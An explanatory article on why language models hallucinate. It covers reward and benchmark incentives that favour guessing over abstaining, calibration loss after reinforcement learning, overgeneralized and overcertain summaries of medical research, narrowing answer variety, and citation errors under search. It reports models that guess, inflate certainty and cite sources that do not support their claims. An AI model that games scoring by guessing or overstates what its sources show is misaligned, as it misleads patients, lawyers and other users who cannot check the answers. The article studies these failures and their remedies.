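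$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose that when two answers have the same content, raters choose the more firmly worded one 60% of the time. By the formula, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If the reward model adds this amount for firm wording everywhere, sounding sure raises the reward of a false answer as much as that of a true one.

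Two studies from 2024 support parts of this explanation. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined preference data used in post-training and found that people were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues found that reward models tended to favour answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

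Reinforcement learning can also distort token probabilities, even when the rewards are accurate. Pretraining favours calibrated probabilities, whereas reinforcement learning favours whichever answer has the highest expected reward. With nothing to hold it back, it would eventually give that answer a probability of 1. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point. The best policy is then:

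$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before this training, $r(y)$ is its expected reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a calibrated model gives the four options in a question probabilities of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer earns 0, each option's expected reward equals its probability. The table shows what happens when $\beta$ is 0.2.

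| | Option A | Option B | Option C | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| After reinforcement learning | 93% | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| After, at a temperature of 2.5 | 61% | 18% | 11% | 11% |

The model has learned nothing new about the question, so option A is still right only 60% of the time on questions like this one. The probability the model gives option A is now 33 points too high. The last row shows that raising the temperature nearly restores the original probabilities, because the training sharpened them without changing their order.

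GPT-4 is the best-known example of this damage. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares the model's probabilities with its accuracy on a set of four-option questions. Before post-training, the two matched closely, with an average gap of 0.007. Afterwards the gap was 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI's 2025 preprint on hallucination reproduces the report's calibration curves as evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models.

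Some of the damage to calibration may be reversible. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that a model trained on human preferences looked poorly calibrated, but that setting its temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that the confidence chat models expressed in words was typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

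Researchers use "lost calibration" in different senses. According to a summary of Vempala's talk on OpenAI's preprint, post-training destroys calibration by scoring "I don't know" the same as an error. Yet Kalai and colleagues also write that a model that does not hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. They mean calibration against the training text, which an assistant has to depart from when it declines to give a birthday it doesn't know.

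A different mismatch, between a model's confidence and its accuracy, harms users. As a remedy, Vempala proposes testing models for behavioural calibration, his term for answering when the chance of being right is high enough and abstaining otherwise. The test requires only the model's answers, which is useful because many commercial systems do not reveal token probabilities.

### Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems

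Developers now also use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through mathematics and programming problems. A program checks the final answer and typically gives 1 point if it is right and 0 otherwise. Training then scores answers as right or wrong, just as benchmarks do, so the proof about guessing applies directly. If every training problem has an answer, the model also never gets a point for saying that a problem cannot be solved.

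For example, if a problem asks how far a train travels in three hours without giving its speed, a model trained only on complete problems may assume a speed and calculate a distance. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems altered to be unanswerable in such ways. They found that standard reinforcement learning could reduce how often models declined these problems by more than 80%.

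The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded models for recognizing them. The models regained much of their lost tendency to decline to answer, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems, and the improvement carried over to some factual questions. This suggests that the choice of problems and rewards causes much of the original loss. But a model can detect a missing speed from the text of a problem, whereas nothing in a question about someone's birthday shows whether the model has learned the date.

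*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions, with 20 datasets that include unknown answers, false premises, missing details and outdated information. Training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training concentrates on. Larger models were not much better at abstaining. A carefully written instruction helped but did not remove the problem.

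Another remedy keeps the answer and trains the model to report how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer and used this reward:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.20 if it claims to be certain and 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, which is the highest expected reward it can get. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while this reward improved it without lowering accuracy.

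These studies test the incentive explanation more directly than the SimpleQA experiment does, because the researchers changed what training rewarded and saw behaviour change. But they used smaller models than the leading commercial systems, and companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini are both OpenAI reasoning models, but only GPT-5-mini abstained often on SimpleQA, so reasoning training evidently does not determine how often a model abstains.

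### Knowledge and abstention on AA-Omniscience

If knowing more made models better at recognizing what they do not know, the most accurate models would also have the lowest hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience, which tests models without web search, allows a rough check because it reports accuracy separately from the narrow hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct.

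When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, the most accurate models did not have the lowest narrow rates. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small, cheap model, had the lowest narrow rate, at under 30%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about three times as high. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

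The current version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and corrected faulty ones, so the scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. The company also keeps some questions private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so any public questions in the training data do not seem to have raised scores much.

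The two strongest results now come from models that behave very differently. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that this Google model has the lowest narrow rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy can't be much above 65%, because that would put its net score in the top three, and those scores all belong to versions of Claude Fable 5.2. The table uses these limits to estimate how often Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong.

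| Model | Right | Wrong | Narrow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest setting | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45–65% | about 2% | 4.2% |

Claude gives more right answers than Gemini, but also about six times as many wrong ones. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When the scoring formula includes a penalty for wrong answers, Gemini overtakes Claude once that penalty reaches somewhere between 1.3 and 3.5 times the credit for a right answer. A quiz player should prefer Claude, while someone who can't check the answers and would be harmed by a false one may prefer Gemini.

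How much a model knows and how willing it is to abstain are therefore largely independent. The tiny LFM3-1.7B has a far lower narrow rate than Claude. In an older snapshot of the original benchmark from Artificial Analysis, the very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, while the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, had a rate of about 63%.

But the narrow rate is an imperfect measure of willingness to abstain because it also depends on accuracy. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and abstains on 40, its narrow rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it abstained on, its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, even though it makes no new errors. This could explain some of the gap between Claude and Gemini, but Claude also gives many more wrong answers in total, so it must be guessing more as well.

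This quirk affects the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking that combines nine benchmarks into one score. AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 100% minus the narrow rate has a weight of 5%. Together they contribute about 10.04 points to Claude Fable 5.2's score. If the model correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its narrow rate would rise to 60% and the contribution would fall to 10.00. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention would always raise the score.

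The index at least gives errors some weight, unlike nine of the ten benchmarks Kalai and colleagues surveyed. Google's recent models have benefited from this. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) attributes Argon's gains partly to fewer hallucinations. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon led both the overall index and AA-Omniscience in October, before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

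The new questions are unlikely to explain such a large change from Gemini 2.5 Pro's narrow rate to Carbon's. Evidently, a developer can make a knowledgeable model abstain far more often within about a year. The published results do not show how Google did this or whether the benchmark's scoring played any part.

### Where the incentive explanation falls short

Developers may have commercial reasons to discourage models from abstaining, even if every benchmark penalizes errors. Xing, a mathematician at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users accustomed to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often admitted uncertainty. With the consistency check, GPT-5 abstained on about 44% of the SimpleQA questions, which would frustrate many users. But SimpleQA is meant to be difficult, so a model should need to abstain much less often on everyday questions.

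A model can also be honest about uncertainty without abstaining. It can give a tentative answer, or give the part it is sure of and leave out a doubtful date. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining ignores phrases such as "I would guess". A benchmark with only these categories gives a hedged error the same score as a confident one, so it does nothing to discourage a confident tone.

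Real questions rarely come with a scoring rule. Someone who asks about a drug dose does not add that a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a right answer is good, so the model has to infer the stakes from the question. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are more realistic in this respect. They suggest that such tests could use penalties suited to each question, though people would disagree about how harmful each error is. Errors can be expensive for lawyers. Voss reports a sanctions order of more than $110,000 over 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

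The explanation also does not easily account for developers who have already accepted lower accuracy in return for fewer errors. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA's standard accuracy measure. Accuracy scores therefore cannot be the only thing that determines which models companies release, even if they favour guessing on the whole.

Finally, better incentives cannot make a model abstain on an error it cannot detect. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check cut wrong answers to about a third for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and to about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. For most of the remaining errors, the model had presumably given much the same wrong answer twice, as DeepSeek V4 Flash often did with redefined words. The model may have had no doubts about these answers, so a penalty for errors might not have made it abstain.

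## Why answers lose qualifications and variety

Schools in Britain and the United States teach that there are seven continents, while many in Latin America count the Americas as one and teach six. If a model's answer is just "seven", it is not false, but it flattens the topic by leaving out the other convention. A summary can also flatten a finding by omitting its limits, even if nothing in the summary is made up.

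Language models can drop qualifications when they summarize medical trials. In one trial, two specific doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarized the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. This summary leaves out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo.

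### Summaries of scientific papers

The dulaglutide summary comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, *Royal Society Open Science*, 2025). Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The 200 abstracts came from leading medical and general science journals.

The researchers classed a text as generalized if it applied a result to a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", described the result in the present tense, or turned it into a recommendation. A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, classified 100 of them and mostly agreed with the first two.

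Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, for five of the models and three ways of asking.

| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
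| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the abstracts did. The Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries contained 40 generalized conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse, but the trend depends on which models one compares. LLaMA 3.3 did much worse than LLaMA 2, which generalized in 51 summaries, whereas ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo, with 41.

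To compare the models with people, the researchers used 100 full medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts generalized about as often as the original articles. The odds that a summary contained a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for the experts. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported this as "five times more likely", but odds and probabilities differ. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalized, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries were, or 2.7 times as many. The experts were also writing for other specialists, and a university press office might generalize more.

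Instructing models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although it helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one, but they did not test that explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction led models to write longer summaries. A single broad claim was enough to class a summary as generalized, so greater length alone could raise the count.

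### Changes in certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for a related error, mostly in newer models. They asked five models to rewrite single sentences and checked whether each rewrite expressed the same degree of certainty as the original. In one case, a radiology report listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature of a chest X-ray, but Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the explanation.

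The table shows how often each model's version was more certain or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
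| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes also accumulated with repeated paraphrasing. Claude raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, made these judgements. It matched the average view of 129 human annotators better than a typical annotator did, but the annotators often disagreed, so any single judgement is uncertain. People also exaggerate, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that the media inflate about 30% of scientific findings.

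The two studies' findings about remedies conflict. In Peters and Chin-Yee's experiments, a temperature of 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that models preserved certainty less faithfully when they always chose the most probable token, which is what a temperature of 0 means. Their prompts for preserving certainty helped somewhat, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's request for accuracy made results worse. The studies measured different things on different models, so neither result can safely be treated as a general rule.

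Models can also draw overly broad conclusions from a body of evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared models' conclusions with those of Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence on a medical question. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the models' conclusions contradicted the review on at least one point. Common failures included overly broad conclusions and more serious errors, such as reversing a treatment's effect.

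Some qualifications are missing from the text a model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model rated a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" barely changed. Writing tools may be removing the hedges, but other changes in how researchers write could also explain the drop.

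### How a taste for the familiar sharpens probabilities

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during post-training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters also prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good, and that this preference reduces variety.

Their derivation starts from the reward. Suppose it has two parts, the real quality of an answer $u(y)$ and a bonus for being typical. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability $\pi_0(y)$ that the base model gives it:

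$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y)$$

The number $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. As the previous section explained, the best policy after reinforcement learning is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty for moving away from the starting point. The bonus contributes a factor of $\exp(\alpha \log \pi_0(y)/\beta)$, which is the same as $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combining the powers gives:

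$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{u(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Training then raises each probability to the power $\gamma$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already most probable.

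Suppose a base model answers the question about continents with "seven" 60% of the time, "six" 30% and "five" 10%, and raters consider all three correct. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, so each probability is squared. The squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. Dividing each square by 0.46 gives the probabilities in the middle column.

| Answer | Base model | $\gamma$ = 2 | $\gamma$ = 4 |
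|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Six | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Five | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

The effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 1/2 or 1/4. It would also make repeated sampling less informative here. At a $\gamma$ of 4, someone who asked ten times would usually get "seven" at least nine times and could easily conclude that no other answer exists.

### Evidence for the bias

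Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a set of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

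This is good evidence that preferred answers tend to be more typical, but it doesn't fully separate a taste for familiarity from other reasons to prefer them. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so raters may have good reason to prefer probable text. GPT-4 also supplied the ratings for one of the four additional datasets, so that dataset provides little evidence about human taste. The HelpSteer estimate uses the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of a whole answer. The estimate therefore supports a positive bias but doesn't show how strongly training sharpens the probabilities.

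Preferences also can't explain all the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues took versions of Tülu 3 70B from different stages of training, had them continue poems, and measured how much the poems differed in meaning.

| Stage | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 20.8% |
| After training on preferences | 10.8% |

About 70% of the total drop in variety came with instruction tuning, before preference training, which teaches the model to favour one answer over another. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu which found that instruction tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers with the same meaning each time they were repeated. This is a fault only where the shared answer is wrong or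 other answers are valid.

Training examples and formatting may also reduce variety. Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about a lighthouse and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers that divide a chat into turns also make answers more alike, even at a high temperature. Several causes seem to contribute, and how much each one matters probably differs between models.

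None of these experiments tested whether a preference for familiar text leads models to drop qualifications from summaries. It plausibly could, since sentences like "statins reduce heart attacks" are more common than ones that give the dose, the patients and the length of a trial. But a summary that omits these details is less faithful to its source, so raters who check the source may rate it lower.

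### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no further training. The user asks for five answers, each with a probability, instead of one. In their theory, a model trained this way gives the most typical response to any request, and when the request asks for several answers with probabilities, that response is a varied list.

One prompt was for a short story beginning "Without a goodbye". In three stories written the ordinary way, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The stories written with verbalized sampling are about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a disc jockey who collapses during a song.

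The method increased measured diversity in poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, it produced a wider range of answers, and nearly all were still correct. The models had already learned these answers, so the added variety did not require the risky novelty considered in the proofs about breadth and errors.

Much of the benefit may come just from asking for a list. Human raters scored the diversity of jokes from 1 to 4, giving 1.83 to jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 to those from a list and 3.01 to those from a list with probabilities. For poems, the probabilities made more difference, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. The method also takes more computation than a single answer,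 and less capable models sometimes write worse answers with it.

### Similar answers from different models

Asking another chatbot may not restore the missing variety. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

They also measured similarity on a wider set of open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations. The score was based on the angle between the answers' vectors, with 1 meaning that the vectors pointed in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. When the researchers pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to a prompt and selected the 50 most similar, these typically came from about eight models.

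Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found the two-cluster description of these results wrong. Of 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river, 4.5% a thief and only 3.3% weaving. Their own set of 750 answers from 15 newer models was less concentrated, with 80.5% mentioning a river. The answers are still very repetitive, with one dominant idea and many rare ones.

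Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. But answers to the same prompt share a subject and format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

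| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| All pairs in one of the original study's tests | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, as grouped by their vectors | 32% |
| Different ideas, as labelled by a language model | 20% |

The original pairs therefore passed the threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. There is still some convergence, but less than the first comparison suggested.

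Neither study compared the models' answers with people's, and people have likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether models narrow the range of human ideas or reproduce a habit people already have.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because a sampling method intended to increase variety had barely helped. Schaeffer and colleagues tried changing the prompt instead, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the prompts mainly made the rarer existing ideas more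 frequent.

### Social groups made uniform

Loss of variety does more harm when the answers are supposed to represent people. Some researchers and companies use language models in place of human participants in surveys and product tests. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Wang and colleagues tested this practice on four models, using studies with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They found that the models misrepresented groups and portrayed them as more uniform than they are. They also warn that prompting a model with an identity can imply that the identity determines what a person thinks.

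The sharpening formula shows how a model can make a group look more uniform than it is, even if it gets the group's most common opinion right. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a policy, 30 oppose it and 10 want a different one. If a model starts with these proportions and training squares them, a simulated sample of 100 would contain about 78 supporters, 20 opponents and 2 people who want a different policy. A researcher who checked only the majority view would not notice that the smallest group had almost disappeared.

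A different prompt, verbalized sampling, can restore some of the spread. Zhang and colleagues had models play people being urged to donate to Save the Children, and compared their donations with those in real conversations. The new prompt brought the range of donations closer to that of real people, and GPT-4.1 then did as well as a smaller model trained on such conversations. But the models' language was still harder to read than people's. Matching the spread of one measurable outcome also does not show that a model accurately represents the people it plays.

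### When an omission matters

Every summary leaves something out, and many users want a short answer. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch replies to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee partly agree. They acknowledge that broad statements are sometimes warranted and useful, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified each broader claim.

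Models do not always leave out too much. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated patient records as better than those written by clinicians at avoiding important omissions. However, only 40.5% of ratings agreed that the AI summaries had no superfluous information, compared with 91.9% for the clinicians' summaries.

A useful test is whether the omission changes what a reader may reasonably infer or do. This test gives different results for three examples that Peters and Chin-Yee count as overgeneralized.

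| Original finding | Model's summary | Does the change matter? |
|---|---|---|
| In adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery *was* associated with fewer obesity-related cancers | In adults with obesity, the surgery *is* associated with fewer such cancers | Rarely, since the patients and the comparison remain |
| In women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Every additional healthy choice lowers these women's risk | Yes, because a reader may infer cause and effect |
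| A vein procedure was safe and feasible in patients with no conventional options | The procedure is safe and effective for such patients | Yes, because a patient may expect a proven benefit |

Brevity is a weak excuse for failing this test. LLaMA's sentence about dulaglutide has 18 words. A 16-word sentence can keep the comparison and the time limit: "Dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes."

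The effect of a missing qualification also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Laypeople took statements like "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Specialists may supply the missing limits from memory, so a summary that is harmless to a cardiologist can mislead a patient.

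ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated these statements as applying even more widely than laypeople did. Peters and colleagues also asked how best to report a significant result with a medium effect. Among people, 6% chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version 52% of the time, but DeepSeek usually agreed with the human majority. The ChatGPT-5 figure comes from repeated runs of one model, so it doesn't show how chatbots in general behave.

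Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, suggest asking whether a reader can recover what a summary left out. A link to the trial helps only if the reader has a reason to follow it. If someone asks how many continents there are, the answer "seven" doesn't show that some people count them differently. That is harmless in a British pub quiz but could mislead someone writing a geography lesson for a school in Mexico. "Seven, though many Latin American schools teach six" would work for both.

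## What search, supplied documents and long conversations change

A chatbot with web search could look up how Mexican schools count the continents instead of relying on what it learned in training. In this process, which developers call retrieval, software fetches documents and places them in the model's input before it answers. The model still writes one token at a time, but each token's probability now also depends on the fetched text. Retrieval can therefore supply a fact the model did not learn in training, but the model may still misread a page or cite it for a claim the page does not support.

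### From question to citation

Suppose a town archive has put Ilse Varnholt's birth record online. Someone who has been discussing her opera with a chatbot asks, "When was she born?"

The model first writes a search query. It can use the conversation to replace "she" with the composer's name, which makes the query more precise than the question. But any wrong assumption also goes into the query. If the model has already called the composer, Ilse Varnholt, a chemist, it may search for "Ilse Varnholt chemist" and find pages about someone else. The model may also skip the search and answer from memory.

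A search engine then returns links, and software fetches the pages. This can supply facts that were missing from the training data or have changed since. For example, a model trained before a museum raised its prices can still give the new price if the software fetches the museum's current page. It fails if the page is wrong or out of date, or if the software can't open it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks the sources models cite, reports that the models tested could not open PDF files directly from search results. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs.

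Long pages may not fit in the input, so software often cuts them into passages and keeps the ones that best match the query. A common method turns the query and each passage into vectors, $q$ and $d$, and compares their directions:

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

If three passages score 0.82, 0.79 and 0.55 and the system keeps two, the third never reaches the model. The score measures how closely a passage resembles the query, so a high-scoring passage may not contain the answer. An article about a concert for Varnholt's birthday might score higher than the register page that gives the date, because the register lists her as "Varnholt, I." among dozens of other names. Selection can also leave out a definition that changes the answer, as it often did with Wu and Xiao's contracts.

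If the right passage reaches the model, copying a date from it is much easier than recalling one. In Hu and colleagues' test, errors about pairs of scientists almost disappeared when the prompt included both profiles. But the model can still follow a common association instead of the passage, or drop a qualification. For example, if the register gives the date of Varnholt's baptism, the model may present it as her date of birth.

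The model writes citations as part of its answer, or a separate program matches sentences to pages afterwards. Neither method guarantees that the page supports the sentence. The website for *HalluHard* gives an example in which a model claims that the SimpleQA benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the paper that introduced it. The reference is correct, but the paper restricts SimpleQA to questions whose answers do not change over time, so a reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the error.

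### How HalluHard checks citations

*HalluHard* has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Outside coding, the model being tested must cite a source for each factual claim.

For each of those three subjects, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations and sampled five claims from every answer, which gave up to 1,500 claims per model. A program built on GPT-5-mini then searched the web and opened the full sources, including PDFs. It checked that the cited source existed and matched the reference, then that its content supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. For coding, the program checked whole answers for invented installation steps, imports and function calls.

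This definition covers more than false statements, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts. For the first three subjects below, the rates are shares of the claims checked, and for coding they are shares of answers.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
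| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons and halved Claude's average. The two increases may be due to chance. Claude's rate on coding rose by 3.3 percentage points, but with 600 answers in each setting, random variation could easily produce a gap of up to about 5 points. GPT's rate on legal cases rose by even less. The results therefore show that search helps on research papers and medical guidelines, but not that it raises the rate in any subject.

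These are better evidence than the scores from Google's FACTS benchmark, which Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* presents as showing that search tools help. FACTS tests models' memory and their use of search with different sets of questions, so a higher score on the search set could mean only that its questions were easier. Hacks/Hackers, a group for journalists and technologists, also points out that Google designed the benchmark and that Google's model has the top score, although a private set of questions makes it harder for developers to train for the test.

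The *HalluHard* rates date from February 2026, and current models probably do better. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking had an average hallucination rate of 53.8%, compared with 64.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. Anthropic has since said that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Search was much better at preventing bad references than at ensuring that sources supported the claims. The table covers the questions about research papers. Its last column shows the share of claims that cited a real source correctly but went beyond its content. Because a claim can fail both checks, this share is calculated by subtracting the rate of bad references from the total hallucination rate.

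| Model | Bad reference | Content does not support claim | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
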